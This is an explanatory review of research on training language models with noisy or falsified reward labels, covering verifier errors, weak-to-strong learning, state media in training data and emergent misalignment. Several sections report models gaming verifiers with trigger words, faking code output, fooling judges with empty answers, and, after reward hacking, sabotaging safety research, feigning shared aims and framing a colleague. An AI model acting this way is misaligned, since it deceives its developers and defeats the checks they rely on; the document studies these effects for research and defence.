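Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards from the start. They proved a "no free lunch" theorem: if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it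 behaves the same way. Its average true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, and doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't solve the problem. The paper constructs cases with many good states and only two corrupt ones, in which even an agent that allows for corruption settles on a bad state. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1.0 in reward per step.

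The first remedy is to let the agent observe a state's reward from other states. An ordinary agent learns the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there, with a broken sensor, but it could also ask someone in the kitchen. If observations from at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, since most of those must give the true value. With three corrupt states, seven are enough. This guarantee relies on the error depending on where the agent is, as it does with a faulty sensor, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who gives the same false report everywhere, as a statistical office can.

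The second remedy is randomised choice, or *quantilisation*. An agent that looks for the highest observed reward is drawn to corrupt states because they look best. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states above a threshold, so it will usually avoid the corrupt ones if they are rare. If a share c of states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √c, and the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √c)²

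The bound is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.53 at 10% and 0.80 at 30%. It assumes that good states are plentiful and that the agent can reach them and stay there. Randomised choice therefore protects against rare errors but offers little protection against an office that falsifies 30% of its labels.

### How random errors weaken the signal

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is the training described earlier, in which a verifier marks a group of attempts at each question. Its best-known algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the group has no effect on the model.

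Suppose the verifier's errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate. The difference is

(1 − false negative rate) − false positive rate = J

Subtracting the group mean doesn't change this difference. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors multiply the average update by exactly J in a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the difference becomes J ÷ σ.

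Rad and colleagues used this to describe how p, the share of attempts that are wrong, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one type of right answer and one type of wrong answer,

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, the model only drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Change is slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a model that never produces a right answer can't start learning.

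The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems while flipping some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
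| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did. Dividing by the standard deviation probably contributes to this. While most attempts are wrong, a high false positive rate raises the standard deviation of the rewards, so the same difference in reward produces a smaller difference in advantage. In groups of eight with 12.8% of attempts right, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers would be about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. False negatives might do more harm in a long enough run, because the same theory predicts that they slow the last stage of training more.

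Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that any positive J should eventually lead to the same accuracy. However, accuracy gaps remained at the end of their own runs. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the idea by training two small models on grade-school mathematics with false verdicts mixed in. The accuracy gap persisted even with far more attempts per question.

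Many developers also add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. The policy then stops improving when the effect of the rewards balances the penalty. A lower J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the final accuracy is lower however long training lasts. Both Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues derive this result, which makes "rate, not fate" a poor guide to training with such a penalty.

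### The growth-target example as a reward

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the 1,000 growth questions and rewards answers that match the office's labels. On the 400 hits, every verdict is correct and J is 1. On the 600 misses, half the labels are false, so the verifier rejects half of the right answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, and J is 0. Over all the questions, both error rates are 30% and J is 0.4. (The J of 0.5 used earlier for scoring rules rates the labels as reports about growth, whereas this one rates verdicts on the model's answers.)

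| | Half of misses falsified | 80% of misses falsified |
|---|---|---|
| J on hits | 1 | 1 |
| J on misses | 0 | −0.6 |
| J on all questions | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| True accuracy of a policy that matches every label | 70% | 52% |

With half of the misses falsified, the rewards contain no useful signal about misses on average, and with 80% falsified they push the policy towards the wrong answer. The overall J is positive in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that number would still expect the policy to learn.

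These averages don't show that a label stays the same between attempts, so a false label gives the same wrong verdict every time. J is therefore −1 on each falsified question and 1 on each of the others, and more attempts at a falsified question only reinforce the error. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each attempt had its own chance of a false verdict, so with a positive J the right answer would earn more reward over many attempts at the same question.

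The result depends on whether the policy can learn which questions have false labels. If the office relabelled misses at random, the true and false labels would push the policy in opposite directions and largely cancel out, unless it memorised individual questions. But if the office relabels narrow misses, the policy can learn the same rule and earn full reward by answering "yes" whenever growth was close to the target.

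False labels are also more harmful when the policy can easily produce the matching answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong label affects training only if some attempts agree with it. If the answer key for a hard mathematics problem gives a random number, usually every attempt earns 0 and the problem has no effect on training. On a yes/no question, the policy can always easily produce the false answer.

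Wrong labels can damage a model even when its answers rarely match them. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on random answers to mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level, depending on the benchmark. A single chance match in a group of 16 answers has an advantage of about +3.9, so a few such matches can have a large influence on training.

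### Which errors do the most harm

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. They concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the verifier's errors.

Policies often tolerate random errors well. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with true rewards. J was −1 on the inverted questions, as it is on falsified ones, but the inverted questions were chosen at random, so the policy had no pattern to exploit. This tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, although an overall J of 0.4 should at worst have slowed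 learning.

Wrong labels do more harm when they match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the answer key. It earned 149% more reward on average than when trained on correct labels, because it already tended to give those answers. But its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct labels, and about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in accuracy across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

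This is probably the closest published experiment to training on falsified statistics. A model trained on years of official announcements will already tend to repeat them, so false labels will reward it for something it already does. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a falsifier concentrates the errors in one type of question, which could be worse.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. They trained models on long sums and changed a perfect verifier so that it also accepted any answer with a certain feature. The table shows how often the trained models gave the right answer on the first attempt.

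| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain conversational word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Models rewarded for using the conversational word added it to reasoning that was mostly sound. Once nearly every attempt earned a reward, the models had nothing left to learn from, so accuracy stopped rising. When the reward was for the programming word, they learned to write something that looked like code and make up its output instead of doing the calculation.

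Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* to predict which of these will happen. It is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger, and it is negative when those answers tend to be worse than others. They trained OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. One phrase with a conditional advantage of −0.13 appeared in 12.8% of the original model's answers, and accuracy ended at about 2%. Another had a value of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9% of answers; the policy stopped using it, and accuracy ended at about 89%.

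In another test, the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. The researchers then changed it to accept errors in only one direction. This reduced false positives at the start but made the final results worse, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate systematically. Falsified labels are also biased in one direction, so a low error rate before training is weak evidence that training on them will work well.

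These results are consistent with the theory about J, which describes the direction of learning at one moment. They show that as the policy learns a trigger, the false positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls to zero or below, even if J started close to 1.

False negatives are usually less dangerous than false positives, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When a verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead added repetitive English text that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models improved at the math problems, though more slowly.

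Real verifiers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A policy can also learn on its own to exploit a language model judge's weaknesses. In one experiment, training against an AI judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted.

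Some false positives are ones the policy cannot exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model with programming tests that passed some faulty programs. Training reward was 8.37 points higher, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

The evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. None of the experiments described here used labels that a real source had falsified for gain.

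### The dispute over random rewards

Training can raise a model's accuracy even when the rewards are coin flips, although J is then zero and training shouldn't help. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

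Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- Shao and colleagues blame clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that it strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) blames contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced steady gains.
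- *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. It finds gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the original model.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so they don't establish which explanation is right. Memorisation best fits the contrast between results on old and new benchmarks, but it doesn't by itself explain why random rewards would lead models to produce memorised answers.

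Shao and colleagues also found that training on wrong labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. This result now looks much weaker, because part of the apparent tolerance of wrong labels came from labels that were actually right. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right, because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checking program missed an equivalent one. They used GPT-5 models and manual checks to remove such cases, which made up 16.4% of the data. When trained on the remaining labels, the model did no better than when it was rewarded for format alone.

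### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have usually tested each remedy against only one kind of error, which may not be the kind a falsifier produces.

| Remedy | Errors in the main tests | Weakness with falsified labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient correction | Random errors and imperfect reward models | Strengthens false rewards along with true ones |
| Better verifier | Right answers rejected for their format, and judges that a policy can fool | Still compares answers with the false label |
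| Relabelling | Wrong answer keys | Needs evidence from outside the source |
| Majority vote with outside checks | Missing labels | The policy may already believe the source |
| Trusted checker on some steps | False positives that a policy can trigger | May need to supply more than half of the verdicts |

**Gradient correction.** El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the verifier's error rates on a calibration sample, then correct each reward with the Rogan–Gladen formula. They subtract the false positive rate and divide by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel the correction, so they also estimate what the standard deviation would be without verifier errors.

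In one test, false positives were added to the rewards at a rate of 20% and false negatives at 30%. Correcting for these errors raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school problems from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% for training without errors. With a real reward model as the verifier, the largest gain from correction was 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. In some tests, Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected rewards than with perfect ones. Correction can't add information that perfect rewards lack, so larger updates or chance probably explain part of that advantage.

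The method is limited when labels are falsified because subtracting the group mean removes the constant in the formula, so the correction only multiplies every update by 1/J. In the growth-target example, every update becomes 2.5 times as large, including those on the 300 falsified questions, which point the wrong way. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on labels that matched the model's own mistakes and found no consistent improvement, even with the true error rates.

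Estimating separate error rates for hits and misses wouldn't help much, because the formula divides by J, which is zero on the misses. If 80% of the misses were falsified, J would be −0.6, and dividing by it would reverse the updates on misses, making them right on average. But a developer who knew which questions were misses could correct the labels instead.

Gupta and Joshi report modest gains from verifiers that recognise more correct answers. TinyV, which uses a small model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Another verifier was far more accurate than a standard checker on a fixed set of answers but added only 0.8 points when used in training.

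Making a judge harder to fool matters more when a policy can exploit its weaknesses. After researchers retrained one judge on known weaknesses, the average number of false positives in a run fell from 655 to 42, and eight collapses no longer occurred. But a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Making a judge harder to fool also doesn't help when the answer key is falsified, because even a perfect comparison with a false label gives a false reward.

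Correcting the labels is the only remedy in the review that worked against wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang took 600 training questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain English into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and a third settled disagreements. The three found errors in 372 of the 600 answers. Five models trained on the corrected answers scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals.

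The researchers could find these errors by examining the questions and databases, but relabelling falsified growth figures depends on the outside evidence and audit methods described earlier. If there is no such evidence, dropping the question from training is safer than guessing the correct label.

**Majority votes as labels.** A model can generate its own training labels by answering each question several times and treating the most common answer as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong attempts were scattered among many answers. They rarely matched the majority, so most of them correctly received no reward. Yes/no questions lack this protection, because when the majority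 is wrong, every wrong attempt matches it and is rewarded.

Longer training often fails. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. A few outside checks can help considerably. *JURY-RL* (2026) confirmed majority answers with formal proofs and did about as well as training on true labels, with averages of 35.40 and 35.56 over nine benchmarks for one model. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose the problems at random. A developer may therefore need a random audit sample to estimate error rates and a second, targeted set of checks for training.

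**Using a perfect verifier on some steps.** Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. The programming word still caused a collapse at that rate, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier.

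Fixed false labels are harder to outweigh. If a share s of the verdicts on a falsified question comes from a trusted checker and the rest from the false label, J on that question is

s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−1) = 2s − 1

The trusted checker has to supply more than half the verdicts before the average training update moves the model in the right direction. It makes more sense to check a suspicious label once and correct it for the rest of training.

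### What to measure during training

The reward can rise while the policy gets worse, so it is a poor guide to progress. A developer should set aside an audit sample, keep it out of training, and test the policy on it at regular intervals. If a policy learned to reproduce every label in the growth-target example, its reward would rise to 100% while its accuracy on the audit sample settled at about 70%. Choosing the version to release by audited accuracy instead of reward would at least avoid favouring the version that best reproduces the labels, including the false ones.

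The developer should also estimate J separately for questions where somebody gains from a false label. An audit of 100 true misses would measure J on the misses with a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a J of −0.6 from 0. The developer should report the false positive and false negative rates alongside J, because the two kinds of error have different effects even when J is the same.

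One audit is enough for labels that don't change, but a verifier needs repeated checks on the policy's latest answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's error rates at the start and end of training. Measuring more often is safer when a policy might discover a trigger, since the false positive rate in one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments reached nearly 100% by about step 50. A sudden rise in the share of groups where every attempt earns a reward is an easy-to-track warning sign. It can also mean that the policy has mastered the questions, so someone has to read a sample of the answers to tell which has happened.

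Measuring accuracy over several attempts can reveal damage that first-attempt accuracy doesn't show. After training on wrong labels, Zhu and Kang's model was slightly more accurate than the original model on the first attempt. When both models had several attempts at each problem, the trained model's accuracy was up to 6.1 points lower. Training had made it more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

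Finally, developers need comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. If either produces most of the improvement, the labels contributed little. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using more than one model family and testing on questions published after the models' training data ends, because a model that has memorized the answers can appear to learn from almost any reward.

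## What models learn from falsified labels

Suppose a developer trains a model on the growth-target questions, and the office has relabelled only narrow misses. Training could have at least four results, and one model can show several of them at once.

| Result | What the model does | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the false labels as noise | Answers no for narrow misses, contradicting the office | Errors are scattered or hard to reproduce, and the model has good evidence from elsewhere |
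| It learns when the source lies | Answers yes for narrow misses on the benchmark, but can still tell a lender that growth fell short | Errors follow a simple rule, and the model has also learned the truth |
| Its beliefs change | Treats narrow misses as real successes and expects tax revenue to match | The source supplies most of what the model sees on the subject |
| It becomes less honest in general | Misleads people on unrelated subjects too | The training examples look like deliberate deception |

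A "belief" here is information that a model uses consistently across different questions and contexts. The conditions in the last column are partly inference, because none of the experiments below compared all four results.

### How far strong models copy a weak supervisor

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on the results. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the larger model achieved:

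share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on true labels. If an office's labels are correct 70% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that copies every label scores 70% and recovers none of the gap, while one that reaches 80% recovers half of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. The results were worse on chess puzzles, where the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10%.

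The language models' original training data included so much human writing that it may have contained many of the answers. A test on images largely avoided this problem because the student model had not previously been trained on any labels. The student reached 64.2% accuracy with labels from a supervisor that was 56.6% accurate, compared with 74.9% with true labels.

Students copied some of the supervisor's errors. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is impossible without sharing some of its mistakes. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, perhaps because one model's mistakes are hard for another to reproduce.

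When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks. Finding the peak requires true labels, so this is another use for an audit sample.

Burns and colleagues also added a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student's predictions being better than the labels, so it could backfire with a model already trained on years of official announcements.

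Falsified labels are probably easier to copy than a small model's mistakes, because they can follow a simple rule, such as relabelling narrow misses. In early tests with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that models trained on the labels did better when the errors were harder to imitate. They warn that human errors may be easy for future models to imitate, which would make their results too optimistic.

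Later work supports this distinction between random and systematic errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the student filters out the teacher's random noise, but the teacher's structural errors limit how good the student can become. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied teachers misled by irrelevant cues, such as the background of a photograph. If an unusual group, such as cows photographed in a desert, made up a different share of the student's data than of the teacher's, the student could fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels. The student did better after retraining on the examples it was most confident about.

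How long a model trains matters in theory too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that with plentiful data a student corrects wrong labels early in training, but that overtraining can then make the student worse.

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on a teacher's labels still lag behind models trained on true labels. It tries to predict which of the teacher's labels can be trusted by examining the teacher's internal activity, which isn't possible when the teacher is a statistical office.

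### Police records

Police forces have used systems that predict where crime will happen or who will be involved. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used such systems and had a documented history of corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. The misconduct it discusses includes falsified reports and planted evidence, so some records were false because an officer gained from them.

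Richardson and colleagues documented the misconduct and its overlap with the use of predictive systems, but they inferred much of the link between the two. In Chicago, records from the period of misconduct went into the city's system. In New Orleans, the evidence pointed to a high risk that this had happened, and in Arizona's Maricopa County too little was public to tell. The researchers therefore describe a raised risk of skewed data, and argue that vendors' assurances don't remove it.

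The study didn't include a comparison with a system retrained on corrected records, so it can't show how much the false records changed any forecast. Still, a system trained on false arrests could plausibly send more patrols to the same streets, and the arrests that followed would seem to confirm its forecast. An audit sample drawn from the same police files would miss the problem.

### State media in training data

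Language models learn mostly from web text, and governments publish a lot of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of government text in six studies, five of them about China.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages matching articles that China's propaganda authorities had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Commercial models could also complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from this material, so it was probably in their training data.

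To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, further training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the state
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
- ordinary Chinese web text.

After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions asked in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. No change would give 50%. The other two training sets had smaller effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

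The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into one language, without being told which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. The researchers also compared 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there. Where the press was less free, models favoured the government more in the local language. The researchers have since repeated this comparison with GPT-5.5 on 38 countries, and they report the same pattern in Good Authority, a political science publication.

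The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and people who write in a language may view their country more warmly without any state pressure. The Llama experiment is better evidence of causation, because scripted news had a larger effect than other news about the same events. But nobody outside the companies that train commercial models knows how closely the experiment resembles that training.

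These studies also measured how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer isn't necessarily false. They don't show whether the models' beliefs changed. A changed belief should appear in every language, but the effect of the scripted news was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share its characters. The models seem partly to have learned what Chinese texts tend to contain, although there was some effect in English too.

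State media's influence is probably greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A model trained on that text would have fewer independent accounts to learn from.

### Censored models that still hold the answer

According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Chinese regulations require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. These companies' models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the models still contain the correct information.

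The researchers wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics with the help of a language model, and chose 90 of the ones that Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, answered least accurately. For the reference answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini and had a Google model verify them. They then tried several ways of getting two Qwen3 models to answer truthfully.

One method was to train the models on honest answers to unrelated questions. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The new training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have stored those facts.

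Two simpler methods also worked: putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before each sensitive one, and having the model continue a text in which an "unbiased AI" was about to speak. Both were also effective on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the falsehoods. The censored models could also recognise their own false answers. When Qwen3 judged its own answers as if another model had written them, it did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini.

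These models had learned to give the official answer without losing the true one, probably because they had read uncensored accounts before the censorship training. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, which made this result more likely. The same methods couldn't recover a growth figure that the office had never published, unless the model could work it out from other evidence.

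### When bad training examples change behaviour elsewhere

Training a model on one kind of bad answer can change its behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

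Training on bad answers can make a model measurably less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers to other questions from 0% to 40.7%. The training also lowered the model's score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the trained model's internal activity towards honesty, using a pattern taken from the original model, raised the score to as much as 79.4%. So the training seems to have changed how the model behaved without destroying its ability to distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones.

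Rewards can have a similar effect when a model earns them by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or through invented documents, and then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims.

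Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most runs produced cheating, but the wider effects were inconsistent. Among models that learned about cheating from documents and went on to cheat, misalignment scores averaged between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this came from a single test in which the model could advance its own position by framing a colleague for misconduct. One version did so 65% of the time. Two of the four models never learned to cheat from the documents alone.

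In a separate experiment, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B received no hints or documents and discovered a wide variety of cheats on their own. They came to cheat often but showed essentially no wider misalignment. The documents in the other experiments may have taught models to associate cheating with bad character, though differences in the models and tasks could also explain the result.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied a case closer to false labels. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. A correct program would fail, but a program could pass by cheating, for example by exiting before the tests ran. Runs that learned to cheat ended with a combined misalignment score between 0.25 and 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise.

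A falsified growth label may be less likely than these examples to make a model dishonest in other ways. Insecure code and a program that escapes its tests look like misconduct, but "growth beat its target" looks like any other answer. If the model has no reason to think the label is false, the more likely harm is that it learns a false belief. The risk of wider dishonesty is probably greater when the model can tell that the rewarded answer is false. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments involved training a model on falsified statistics.

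Ordinary tests may miss the damage that bad training data does to a model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 good examples didn't remove the problem.

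In another of their experiments, 20% of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. Falsified labels also cluster in one kind of question, so a model trained on them could be honest about most subjects but mislead people about, for example, anything involving an official target.

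### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Developers who can't fix a faulty reward can change the instructions the model receives during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using instructions that explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour and are removed before the model is used. The idea is that a model that cheats on request is only following instructions, so training is less likely to make it dishonest elsewhere.

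MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling models cheating was acceptable was the most reliable of the remedies they tried against the spread of misalignment. Jose and Stastny confirmed the result on Llama. Models given this message still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time while the training instructions pointed to the loophole, and hardly ever once the researchers removed that hint.

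Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from such instructions. In their test on the smallest model, runs with the instructions showed the highest misalignment on two measures. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instructions can also become a trigger for bad behavior. After training on insecure code or obvious lies, models behaved well on standard questions but badly when given instructions of a similar form, even harmless ones. The problem was smaller when the model had written its own training examples or the examples included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

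Teaching a model in advance that cheating is acceptable has worked less well. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended that view in debates. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. The model's statements about cheating were therefore a poor predictor of how further training would affect it.

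*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) had more success by first training models to associate unsafe behaviour with specially learned words. After later training on risky advice, these models gave misaligned answers to similar questions 21% of the time, compared with 49% for models without the preparation. On other questions, the rate fell from 41% to 17%. Changing the instructions during the later training still worked better on similar questions and about equally well on others.

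### Labelling data by source

A developer can avoid teaching a model a falsehood by naming the source in the question. In the growth-target example, the 300 false labels become accurate if the question changes from "Did growth beat its target?" to "Did the office report that growth beat its target?", because the labels record what the office reported. A model trained on the second question can learn to predict announcements without being rewarded for a false claim about the economy.

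Even with this change, the model needs questions about actual growth, with independently checked answers, to learn how growth turned out. With enough of them, it could learn how often the office's "yes" is false, and perhaps that this happens mostly with narrow misses.

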